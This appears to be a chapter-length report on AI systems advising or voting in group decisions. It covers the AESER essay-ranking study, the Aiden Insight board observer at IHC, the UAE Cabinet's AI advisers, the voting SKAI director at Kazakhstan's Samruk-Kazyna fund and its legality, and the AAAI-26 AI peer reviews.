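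The more experienced teacher found AESER's question about organisation out of place. She supposed that AESER had picked up the word from their conversation and asked about it while the two of them were moving the discussion forward. In fact, AESER had taken the question from the list of score differences, and a pause had triggered it.

The two teachers eventually suggested that AESER change its ranking. It did, and the vote was unanimous. Theirs was the only one of the ten groups whose decision differed from the ranking AESER first presented.

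### How much the vote mattered

Nine of the ten groups ended with AESER's original ranking, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AESER dominated them. In seven of the groups, one teacher had reached the same ranking alone before hearing AESER, so a vote at that point would have given the same result by two to one. AESER's vote would have been decisive in all seven, since the teachers were split.

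By the final vote, the dissenting teacher in five of the seven split groups had adopted the ranking that AESER and the other teacher shared, so discussion had already settled the matter. In the other two groups, the dissenter had moved closer but still differed, so AESER's vote must have decided the places still in dispute.

It is harder to say who changed the dissenters' minds. Several credited the other teacher's arguments, not AESER's. But one teacher said she began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. Zheng and colleagues see a possible conformity effect, in which a minority gives way to a majority because it is outnumbered. AESER's introduction may have strengthened this effect by mentioning training on about a thousand student essays, which half the teachers said made AESER more credible. The researchers speculate that dissenters saw many unseen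 human graders behind those data.

An AI that presented the same ranking but had no vote might have had the same effect. The study did not test this, because AESER had a vote in every group. It also included no committees without an AI, so it did not measure how often a dissenting teacher gives way to a colleague anyway.

### What the teachers thought of its voice and its vote

Nineteen of the twenty teachers disagreed with the survey statement that the group would have decided better without AESER. Many thought AESER made the discussion more objective. One teacher said that in ordinary grading meetings, colleagues defend their own students, and another estimated that senior teachers' statements carry more than 90% of the weight. With AESER in the meeting, teachers felt that they focused on the essays and talked less about one another. Twelve said they valued its questions, which prompted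 them to reflect. In four groups, AESER drew attention to details the teachers had missed.

These are the teachers' impressions. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions improved, because they regard essay ranking as a task with no correct result. The two teachers in a group also tended to have similar experience, so the study did not test whether an AI member can reduce a senior colleague's influence.

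Opinion on the vote was more divided. Eight teachers explicitly supported an equal vote, one of them because AESER's training gave it an advantage over many new teachers. Five strongly opposed it, even when the researchers brought up what AI might become. Others wanted to give AESER's vote less weight, observe it over a long period first, or have plenty of time to talk with it before each decision. In the survey, eleven of the twenty preferred AESER to work as an assistant.

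Three of the five opponents doubted that AI could fully match a human teacher, an objection that better systems might answer. The fourth, who taught essay writing, felt that an AI giving different scores would weaken her control over her teaching. The fifth expected people "in awe of the data" to follow AESER anyway, and thought that also giving it a vote would make it more powerful than the humans. On a committee of three, AESER would have a majority if one teacher copied it.

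### Why they called it rigid

The teachers' main complaint was that AESER did not respond to what they said. One observed that it stated its position in the first round and basically never changed it, whatever she and her colleague argued. In the survey, teachers felt less heard by AESER than by the other teacher and got along with it less well, and both differences were statistically significant. AESER kept repeating the same sentences. It also lacked the shorthand teachers use with each other, such as "climax" or an ending that echoes the beginning.

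The quoted sentences also misled some teachers into thinking that AESER judged an essay sentence by sentence, although the network combined information from the whole text. One teacher feared that it would reward weak students who insert a few advanced sentences from a template. Some doubts about giving AESER a vote were therefore based on a misunderstanding of how it worked.

Language models have since removed many of the limits behind these complaints. A current model can discuss whether Essay C is off-topic, answer an objection and revise its ranking. The study is therefore outdated as evidence of how well an AI can take part in a discussion. The wizard may even have made AESER look better than a fully automated system of its day, since he shielded it from errors such as misheard speech. The worries about control and excessive deference do not depend on clumsy conversation and could grow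 as AI members become more persuasive. Interviews with twenty teachers can show that people hold such views and why, but not how common the views are.

### Experiments with language models

Zheng and colleagues suggested that an AI might serve a group better as a conflict mediator or a challenger, and a lot of later research gave language models such supporting roles. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested them as facilitators without a vote, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested one as a challenger. In *Out of sync* (2026), seventeen student teams worked with an AI teammate over five weeks. One version of the teammate asked what-if questions when a team agreed too quickly, but its designers barred it from supplying final answers.

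*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model came closer to full membership. In it, 81 student teams chose a pilot for a fictitious airline. Each student knew only some of the facts about the candidates, and the team could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot based on ChatGPT that held all the facts. The rest had two people and a version of Alex that held only the facts a third person would have had.

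Teams with Alex chose more accurately than all-human teams when Alex had all the facts, but not when it had only a member's share of them. The researchers attribute the second result partly to mistrust, and they had noted beforehand that no human on those teams could confirm the facts that only Alex had. Alex could answer questions and discuss the candidates by chat, but it had no vote, and the humans recorded the team's decision.

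*Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration* (Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl, 2025) reports an experiment with 35 teams on decisional ownership, or how far a decision belongs to the humans or to the AI. Human ownership improved the team climate, while AI ownership had no significant effect overall. When people saw the AI as a teammate, however, its ownership also improved the climate. A sense of shared ownership is different from a formal vote, but if the result carries over to voting, people might resist an AI's vote less when the AI is more convincing as a colleague.

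In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2025), engineering students designed bridges with two AI teammates, each of which had a vote. According to a summary by OAIMA, an industry association, 175 students each worked through 30 rounds. In every round, the student and both AIs proposed a next step, then voted independently, and the majority won, so the two AIs could outvote the human. Students who lost such a vote showed no strong negative emotions if the chosen step turned out well. A single AI that was often wrong made the team perform significantly worse.

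This suggests that people may accept an AI's vote when they can see that it gets good results. A committee that ranks essays can't check an AI's votes this way. The paper describes the bridge teams making proposals and voting on them, but no debate, so the experiment offers little evidence about an AI that can argue for its vote.

It is still not known whether attitudes to the vote changed once AI could argue, because no published experiment appears to have repeated the AESER interviews with people who had shared a committee with a voting language model, or to have varied an AI member's voice and vote separately. Related studies have varied other factors. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of AI members from none to three quarters and, in other groups, how firmly the AIs held to their own choices. A University of Bath thesis, *Understanding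 social influence on decision making in human-AI teams*, varied how it presented the formal authority of human and AI advisers, and found that this alone made no significant difference to people's decisions.

Some evidence suggests that fluent language has not made AI an equal member of groups. *Coordinating Minds* (2026), a randomised trial with students, found that all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than teams with an AI. Natali and colleagues (2026) found that people deciding in groups relied less on AI and gave it a more peripheral role. Neither result measures support for giving an AI a vote.

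A direct test would put the same language model on several sets of committees, giving it a voice, a vote, both or neither, and record members' opinions before and after it spoke. Each committee should have at least three human members, because with only two, as in the AESER study, taking away the AI's vote would also mean that both humans had to agree to reach a decision.

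## Advisory seats without a vote: an Abu Dhabi company board and the UAE Cabinet

Two bodies in the United Arab Emirates have chosen to give an AI an advisory role without a vote. International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate with more than 1,000 subsidiaries, appointed an AI observer called Aiden Insight to its board in February 2024. In June 2025 the federal government announced that an AI system would advise the Cabinet. Most public information about both cases comes from the organisations themselves or from companies that sell the software.

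### Aiden Insight and its builders

IHC's announcement (2024) listed five tasks for Aiden: continuous data analysis, risk assessment, support for strategic planning, tracking innovation, and monitoring ethics and compliance. Aiden would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer and offer insights during discussion. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was building it with Microsoft. Two weeks later, G42 (2024) explained that Aiden was IHC's name for BoardNavigator, a product it planned to offer to boards worldwide. The product used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and combined a client's records with market data.

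By November 2024 Aiden had a different builder. Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, reported IHC's answers to questions from the newspaper Aletihad and named only Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, as the builder. IHC (2024) had said at the time of the G42 version that it helped the board make "well-informed decisions" at its first meeting, but Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* later described that version as an early pilot. The seat stayed with the name Aiden while the software behind it changed. IHC's *Corporate Governance Report* for 2024, which summarises the board's resolutions, mentions no vote on the change.

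Several directors can use Aiden at once through IHC's digital platforms. If a director disagrees with a recommendation, IHC says, Aiden presents the data and reasoning behind it. By February 2025, according to IHC (2025), Aiden could also converse by voice and had a dashboard with financial data from every subsidiary. Version 2.0 followed in May. IHC (2025) said that it ran on servers in the UAE and included a live news feed and AskIHC, a tool that gives directors pre-analysed figures. In December 2025, Aleria's chief executive still cited the IHC observer as a key collaboration, in StorageNewsletter's *Aleria Partners with Nvidia to Accelerate the UAE's Sovereign AI* (2025).

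### What Aiden advised

Aiden first attended on 6 May 2024. IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said afterwards that Aiden had given a breakdown of the company's performance, suggested ways to raise revenue and offered a plan to cut costs. After the third-quarter meeting, IHC (2024) reported that Aiden had recommended a task force to collect overdue payments, clearer records of transactions, refinancing to reduce the cost of debt, and more use of AI in the legal, personnel, procurement and finance departments. It had also advised IHC to go ahead with a 1.8 billion dirham share buyback.

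The buyback is the only item on the list that outsiders can compare with a board decision. The governance report shows that the directors approved a programme of up to 5 billion dirhams on 6 May, six months before IHC published Aiden's advice. When Aletihad asked whether Aiden had suggested the programme, IHC replied that the board had initiated it and that Aiden "supported the decision, recognising the board's rationale".

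Aiden may have been right to agree. But, as in the flood-barrier example, advice is informative only if different facts would have changed it. An adviser that endorses whatever the board has decided can make the board more confident but gives it no new information. The advice on record-keeping is better evidence of independence, because it pointed to legal and financial risks from IHC's high-profile acquisitions, and IHC published it anyway.

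IHC has also claimed more direct effects. It told Aletihad that Aiden had found a pattern in financial data that human analysts had not immediately seen, leading to a "significant cost-saving opportunity", but it did not give the amount or describe the pattern. In February 2025 Shueb said that senior executives had "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations, without saying which ones.

Shueb's statement suggests that much of Aiden's influence may bypass the board's votes, because executives can act on its recommendations under powers the board has already delegated to them. IHC also says that Aiden "executes tasks" and manages workflows. Its role in the company therefore goes beyond observing the board, and a ban on voting does not limit this other work.

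### What outsiders can check

IHC says that Aiden can connect to any of its financial and operational systems, but does not say who decides which ones it uses. Directors can ask Aiden their own questions, though someone must choose which figures AskIHC analyses in advance. In Finance Middle East's *AI board observers can boost investor confidence through data-driven decisions*, IHC's strategy chief, Peter Abraam, said that the company reduces bias by preparing the data carefully, auditing the algorithms and keeping people involved, but he gave no audit results.

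All the directors can see the same information. IHC presents this as an advantage, and it does prevent one director from gaining an edge through a private AI briefing. Senior executives also work with Aiden, but shareholders see only what IHC chooses to publish, including first-person statements attributed to Aiden that describe it as "a C-level AI". IHC does not explain how it produces or edits these statements.

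The board secretary's minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they record Aiden's advice. The governance report's summary of resolutions does not mention any advice from Aiden, but this is weak evidence because the summary also omits Aiden's appointment, which the report lists elsewhere among the board's decisions for the year. IHC has not publicly identified any board decision that would have been different without Aiden.

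### The UAE Cabinet's advisory member

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Its advisory status implies that it has no vote. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system would support decision-making, analyse decisions in real time, give technical advice and make government policies more efficient. The announcement did not include who would build the system, what data it would use or whether anyone would record its advice.

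It is unclear whether the system took up these seats in January 2026. Later announcements show the government expanding its use of AI but do not describe this adviser at work. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The change was part of a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

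On 2 September 2026 the prime minister announced the launch and first use of a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, compare practice abroad and make recommendations. They are to work with ministers around the clock and check whether decisions are carried out. The article calls the system new and does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so the Cabinet AI Advisor could be the promised adviser under another name, a replacement for it or a separate project.

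The questions about Aiden are even harder to answer for the Cabinet's system. Ministers are the intended users, but the published descriptions omit who sets the assistants' questions, who else sees the answers and whether Cabinet minutes include them. They contain no example of a decision that changed. Without public examples, only insiders could judge the system's influence. The lack of examples does not show that ministers ignore it, since confidentiality is one of its stated principles.

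At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of agentic AI and the new adviser, to keep work going and speed up decision-making. This system could matter more than the advisory seat. The AI has a proposal right if it drafts decisions that ministers must approve, but it has a decision right, whatever its title, if some decisions can take effect without a minister's approval. Khaleej Times reports only that the system will operate "within a governed framework".

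Emirati experts told the state news agency, WAM, that the adviser would not replace ministers' judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, said that AI's growing role needed clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. WAM published the comments in *Emirati experts* (2026) nine days after the launch, so they are expectations rather than observations.

### When the advised body controls its adviser

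An investor's board observer usually answers to someone outside the company, but Aiden does not. IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chairs G42, and *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024) described both companies as part of a $1.5 trillion empire he controls. Aleria is even closer to IHC, which developed it in-house, according to The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026).

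The UAE government likewise controls the systems that advise it. The renamed ministerial council, one of the bodies due to receive AI advice, also supervises the spread of AI across federal operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

A company that controls its AI adviser can keep its secrets in-house, inspect the software and switch it off. An adviser whose aims are close to the board's can also communicate more precisely, as Crawford and Sobel's model shows. But a board is supposed to act for all shareholders, and an adviser built to suit the controlling owner could share that owner's bias against smaller shareholders. The directors might not notice if they shared the bias too.

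Control also makes candour harder to guarantee. *AI in the boardroom* (Halligan, 2024) reports experts' view that an AI adviser might be able to see past office politics. Although Aiden has no career to protect, the people who build it and choose its data do. Neither IHC nor the UAE government has announced protection for its AI adviser, or for the people who maintain it, comparable to an Advocate General's independence.

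The builder may have its own interests, too. In November 2024 Aiden recommended faster adoption of AI across IHC's departments, and in May 2025 it recommended integrating its own insights into the company's governance through Aleria's "collaborative ecosystem". This may have been good advice, but a human consultant who recommended more of their own firm's services would normally have to declare an interest. IHC says that Aiden's lack of a vote "ensures objectivity", but an adviser without a vote can still gain from a decision, as an investment bank may when a merger it advised on goes ahead.

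Aleria also supplies an AI adviser to ADQ, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs as well. If both boards rely on similar software, the same flaw could mislead both, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the advice was right.

### Who answers for a decision based on AI advice

Directors cannot investigate everything themselves, so company law lets them rely on others. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors may rely on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent. A legal services firm argues on Mondaq that this rule does not cover AI, because an AI is not a person who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility.

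On this view, directors can still use AI analysis, but their legal protection depends on the people who check it. Suppose an AI estimates that a supplier is worth €40 million. If the finance director tests the assumptions, corrects the figure where necessary and presents it as her own valuation, the board can rely on her. If the directors accept the AI's figure unchecked, they may have failed to inform themselves properly. According to the article, courts have often held directors liable for making an uninformed decision, not for making a wrong one. Delaware law does not govern IHC, but Abraam similarly says that Aiden must not replace human judgement.

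Aghion and Tirole associate a better adviser with a weaker incentive to investigate, but legal responsibility may offset this. A director who could be personally liable for an uninformed decision has a reason to investigate even when the AI is usually right. However, the rule helps only to the extent that someone checks the AI's work. If the finance director trusts the AI as completely as the board trusts her, the directors have someone to rely on, but her signature adds no independent judgement.

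### How boards used AI in 2026

Few boards have gone as far as IHC. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* found that some directors had used AI for personal tasks but very few had integrated it into their boardroom work. A small group used language models to prepare for meetings or test assumptions during them.

Companies that serve boards describe wider use of AI. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed companies to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), which cites a report in The Times. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and reduce human bias. The agent apparently has no seat, but planning an agenda can affect which proposals a board considers, so an assistant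 that works only before a meeting may have more influence than an observer who speaks during it.

Other boards use AI to challenge them. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. When directors are evenly split and agree to follow the AI, its advice decides the outcome, as a casting vote would.

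In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make as AI improves. These boards have not necessarily set any limits. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the subject is urgent, and its respondents may be more interested in AI than most directors. The firm's chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects that AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree with the directors, but she called giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

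## A voting AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

Kazakhstan has taken the step that Begg called dangerous. In September 2025 its government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's shares in the national railway and much of the energy and mining industries. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall he knew of other boards that had given an AI a seat and a vote, though he called this "very uncommon". SKAI's appointment has produced stock exchange notices, annual reports and a legal dispute, so outsiders can examine the effect of its vote.

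### Election and first meeting

The government is the fund's only shareholder. The statute that governs the fund, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012), gives the government the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. On 25 September 2025 the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an assistant to the president, leaving six directors, according to a Kazakh stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI joined the board the next day, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025.

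The seat carries considerable power. Under the statute, the board decides on share issues, large loans and purchases of 10% or more of another company. It also appoints every senior manager except the chief executive, and sets the pay and bonuses of them all.

On 2 October the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that people and technology were starting to make decisions together. Marabai reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* that SKAI would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

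SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model that belongs to the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. The fund says that SKAI analyses laws, internal rules, board decisions since 2008 and other records. It runs in a closed system on Al Farabium, a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. According to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*, the fund's group uses a quarter of the machine's capacity, and customers in Kazakhstan and abroad rent the rest.

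SKAI first took part in a meeting later that October, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. The directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to an official summary, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% from the same period of 2024, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the group would far exceed its plan for the year.

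The figures were relevant because Bektenov was pressing the fund to buy more domestically, but an employee could have read them out. One of the 2024 figures also looks wrong. The summary gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025 but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for 2024, and there should normally be at least one contract per producer. The press office, rather than SKAI, may have made the mistake.

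### How SKAI voted

Zhakupov said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but the official summary gives no results. In January 2026, the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). He said that it wrote an opinion on every item and voted on that basis, and that it had voted in favour of practically all the items, as had the other directors.

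That is between 18 and 42 votes. "Practically all" leaves room for a few votes against or abstentions. Those would be the clearest evidence of whether SKAI reaches its own conclusions, but he did not identify them.

Attendance figures in the annual report show that no more than six human directors took part in any meeting after SKAI's election. A seventh joined on 20 December but attended none of the three meetings held before the end of the year. If a simple majority decides and all six humans vote, SKAI's vote changes the result only when they split three against three. Directors who almost always agree will rarely split evenly, so SKAI's vote has probably not decided anything.

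SKAI's agreement may also be weak evidence that a proposal is good. If the developers trained it on what the board approved in the past, it may favour similar proposals even where the board's judgement was poor. It would then tend to make the same mistakes as the other directors, which is the case of shared errors in the jury calculations. The published descriptions do not make clear whether the developers trained the model on the archive or only gave it the documents to search. The fund could test for the problem by showing SKAI proposals that later failed, with only the papers that the directors had at the time.

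SKAI missed one of the seven meetings held after its election. The annual report attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons", but it is unclear what that means for software. Perhaps the board met once between SKAI's election and its first use.

### From independent director to pilot member

The fund has changed how it describes SKAI's place on the board. At the launch and to the stock exchange, it described SKAI as an independent member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report for 2025, lists SKAI as one of eight members but identifies only four of them, all human, as independent directors. The audit committee consists entirely of independent directors, so this classification would keep SKAI off it.

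The annual report describes the board's use of AI in general more modestly, as processing information, analysing data and preparing recommendations "to support decision-making". The same description would fit Aiden Insight, the non-voting observer at IHC.

A third description appears in a draft document that the state railway company, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy (KTZ), filed in 2026 for a planned share listing in Hong Kong. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* names the prime minister, the fund's chief executive and the four independent directors, then SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". It says the government appointed SKAI to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The document does not mention a vote, an end date for the pilot or a way to judge whether it has worked.

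The stock exchange counts SKAI as an official member of the board, although "additional" could suggest otherwise. The board had six directors when Sharlapayev left, and SKAI and one presidential official joined in the next three months. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) then listed the total as eight. SKAI therefore still formally had a full seat, and neither the sustainability report nor the listing document says that it had lost its vote. The fund and the railway may have chosen more cautious wording because lawyers had begun to question the appointment.

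### Whether a director must be human

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's joint-stock company law allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, on a board of directors. The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the fund how SKAI could lawfully sit on its board. The fund replied by citing Article 8(1) of its own statute, under which the board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder.

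The fund's argument depends on Article 2(3) of the same statute, which applies joint-stock company law to the fund's group "unless otherwise provided". If the government's right to elect the board is such an exception, the government may elect anyone or anything. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, finds this unconvincing because Article 8(1) specifies who elects the directors but sets no rules on who can be one. If it removed the ordinary eligibility rules, the government could also put a company on the board, which domestic Kazakh law does not allow.

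The fund says the joint-stock company law does not restrict the government's choice of directors, but its own sustainability report says the criteria for electing them follow that law. The statute also counts against the fund, because it names outsiders explicitly where it admits them. Article 9 allows experts who are not directors to join board committees, and sets aside money for consultants on questions before the board. The fund could use that money to buy AI analysis for its directors without putting an AI on the board.

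QAMS also wrote to the national regulator, the Agency for Regulation and Development of the Financial Market, and published the reply. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, a January 2026 article by the Russian news agency TASS, quotes from it. The regulator wrote that only a natural person may be a director and that this rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whatever its ownership or the state's share in it. It added that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, and that an independent director must be a person with professional judgement and personal and fiduciary responsibility.

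The letter explains the law but does not remove SKAI from the board. QAMS said it had also asked the Prosecutor General to assess the appointment. Ten months later, in November 2026, Birchall reported that SKAI was still on the board as a pilot.

An AI could not be elected to a board in Delaware either, because section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. Section 155 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, which leaves room for another company to hold a seat, although Parliament voted in 2015 to restrict that practice. An AI still does not qualify, because it is neither a human being nor a company.

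Where a company may still be a director, the British rule would let it hold the seat and vote as an AI recommends. The company would owe a director's duties and could be sued for breaching them, whereas nobody can sue SKAI. According to Ospanov, the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone in the Kazakh capital, also recognises corporate directors. Delaware does not allow them, but a human director there could still choose to follow an AI on every vote.

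### Whether a court could undo the board's decisions

Even if SKAI's appointment is unlawful, the board's decisions do not automatically become invalid. Ospanov explains that Article 58 of the joint-stock company law allows a director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision to challenge it in court if the board broke the procedures in the law or the company's charter. A shareholder can do so if the decision broke the law or the charter and harmed the rights or legitimate interests of the shareholder or the company.

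The government, which elected SKAI, is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder. A human director who wanted to sue would have to challenge a board that the prime minister chairs. Investors in the fund's bonds or subsidiaries could lose money if a court cancelled a decision, but they are neither directors nor shareholders of the fund. That may be why QAMS wrote to the regulator and the Prosecutor General instead of suing. A future government could still use its right to sue as shareholder to try to reverse a decision.

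Ospanov advises investors who make deals with the group to ask for written promises that they will be compensated, including for lost profits, if a court invalidates a decision because of SKAI. Ospanov also advises buyers of the group's securities to ask the fund and the authorities to confirm that decisions made with SKAI's participation are lawful.

The risk to the decisions of 2025 seems small. Five human directors took part in all 21 meetings that year, which is more than half of a board of seven or eight. If a court ruled that SKAI had never been a director and removed its vote, every meeting would still have had a quorum, assuming a quorum is a majority. Every decision would also still have had enough votes if the human directors were as united as the fund's official suggested. However, a court could hold that SKAI's participation invalidated the procedure regardless of the vote count.

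Close votes are riskier. If SKAI cast the deciding vote to buy a company, later removing that vote would reverse the decision, and the sellers might already have spent the money. SKAI's vote is therefore legally safest when it doesn't affect the outcome. A "but for" test like the one in the US House of Representatives would avoid the problem, but it would make SKAI's vote as symbolic as the delegates' votes.

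### Absentee ballots and the people who operate SKAI

In 2025 the board held five meetings in person and 16 by absentee vote, in which directors send in ballots instead of gathering. At least two of the seven meetings after SKAI's election must therefore have been absentee votes. Since SKAI missed only one of the seven, it must have cast at least one absentee ballot. It probably cast more, because three of the seven meetings took place in the last twelve days of December.

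Under Article 58(4), an absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive on time to form a quorum. Ospanov asks who signs SKAI's ballot and whether the board should count it towards the quorum. He assumes that human operators upload the papers, set up SKAI's participation and sign on its behalf. This could break Article 54(1), which forbids directors to delegate their work. The fund has described how SKAI forms an opinion but hasn't explained how that opinion becomes a ballot.

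Operators could influence the vote before anyone signs. They could leave out a report or phrase the question to favour approval. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so an operator who disliked the first answer could ask again and submit the second. The operator would then hold the decision right, and SKAI's name on the ballot would hide that. To rule this out, the fund would have to record every document, question and answer, and show the record to the other directors.

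Who operates SKAI matters because the board supervises the fund's managers. The fund has not named the operators, but its digital chief explained SKAI's work to the press, so they may well work for him. In that case, the people who run SKAI report to managers whose pay SKAI votes on. The chief executive already has a seat on the board, so if his staff could also influence SKAI's vote, management would have some control over two of the board's eight votes.

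The fund's rules on conflicts of interest do not fit SKAI well. Directors must declare their conflicts when they take office and regularly afterwards, and they may not vote on matters where they have one. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom would presumably have to step aside when the board discussed that company. SKAI depends on Kazakhtelecom's computers, but it has no financial interest to declare. The people who build and operate SKAI might have such an interest, but the published rules do not require them to declare it.

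SKAI is also the name of a wider AI system that the fund is building for its companies. One part, SKAI Data, collects real-time production and financial figures from four energy companies, and the fund planned to connect the rest of its companies during 2026. Zhakupov told the government in January that within two years AI would take part in 70% of management decisions. If the fund comes close to that target, the software will probably affect far more decisions through managers than through its vote on the board, which considered 79 matters in all of 2025.

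On 12 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov and the head of KTZ, among others suspected of corruption-related crimes, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). Some analysts who spoke to Forbes.kz for *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) expected mainly harm to the fund's reputation, while others saw deeper failures of governance, including interference in the fund's subsidiaries.

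The government had said that SKAI would reduce "the influence of human factors" and make the fund more transparent. The arrests do not show that SKAI failed, since the suspicions are unproven and may concern matters that never reached the board. But SKAI has no access to the open internet and depends on the records people give it, so it would be unlikely to detect wrongdoing that they kept out of those records.

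## Written analysis without a score: AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used an AI to review papers for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one AI-written review. Unlike SKAI, which writes an opinion on each matter before its board and then votes, the AI reviewer gave no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who helped run this pilot, describe and evaluate it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

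### How a large conference chooses papers

Computer scientists publish much of their leading work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), for example, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions in 2026. At ICML, reviewers assess and score their assigned papers and recommend a decision (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). An area chair guides the discussion of each paper and makes a recommendation. Senior area chairs then discuss borderline papers and help the programme chairs make the final decisions.

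AAAI-26 used a similar process, but in two phases. In Phase 1, at least two people reviewed each paper, and a senior committee member and an area chair recommended whether it should continue. Authors could not reply before a paper was rejected in this phase. Papers that continued received more reviewers, and *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that each had at least three human reviews. Their authors could respond to the reviews, and the reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores. Finally, the senior committee member and area chair recommended a decision.

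A reviewer's score can influence someone who only skims the review, because scores are easy to average and compare with a cut-off. It is still not a vote, since senior members can recommend against the average. If the AI gives no score, a senior member who wants to know its assessment of a paper has to read its reasons.

AI scores can also be too generous. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-written reviews rated papers substantially higher than human reviewers did. The gap was largest for weak papers, and the AI would have accepted some that people would have rejected.

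### What the AI could say, and who saw it

When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that the AI would not replace human reviewers, make automated decisions or give numerical ratings, and that human experts would review everything it wrote. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) added that the AI would make no recommendations. Biswas and colleagues confirm that the system's basic instruction ruled out scores and recommendations.

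Keeping the promise of human review depended largely on senior committee members. The organisers inspected early results for the first 30% of papers and later checked the finished reviews that a second AI model had flagged. For the rest, they relied on senior members to spot bias or inappropriate content as they read.

According to AAAI's instructions for reviewers, senior members and area chairs could read an AI review as soon as the system had produced it. Reviewers and authors saw it when the decision came out if the paper was rejected in Phase 1, and otherwise at the start of the authors' response period. All human reviewers therefore had to write their first assessments without the AI review.

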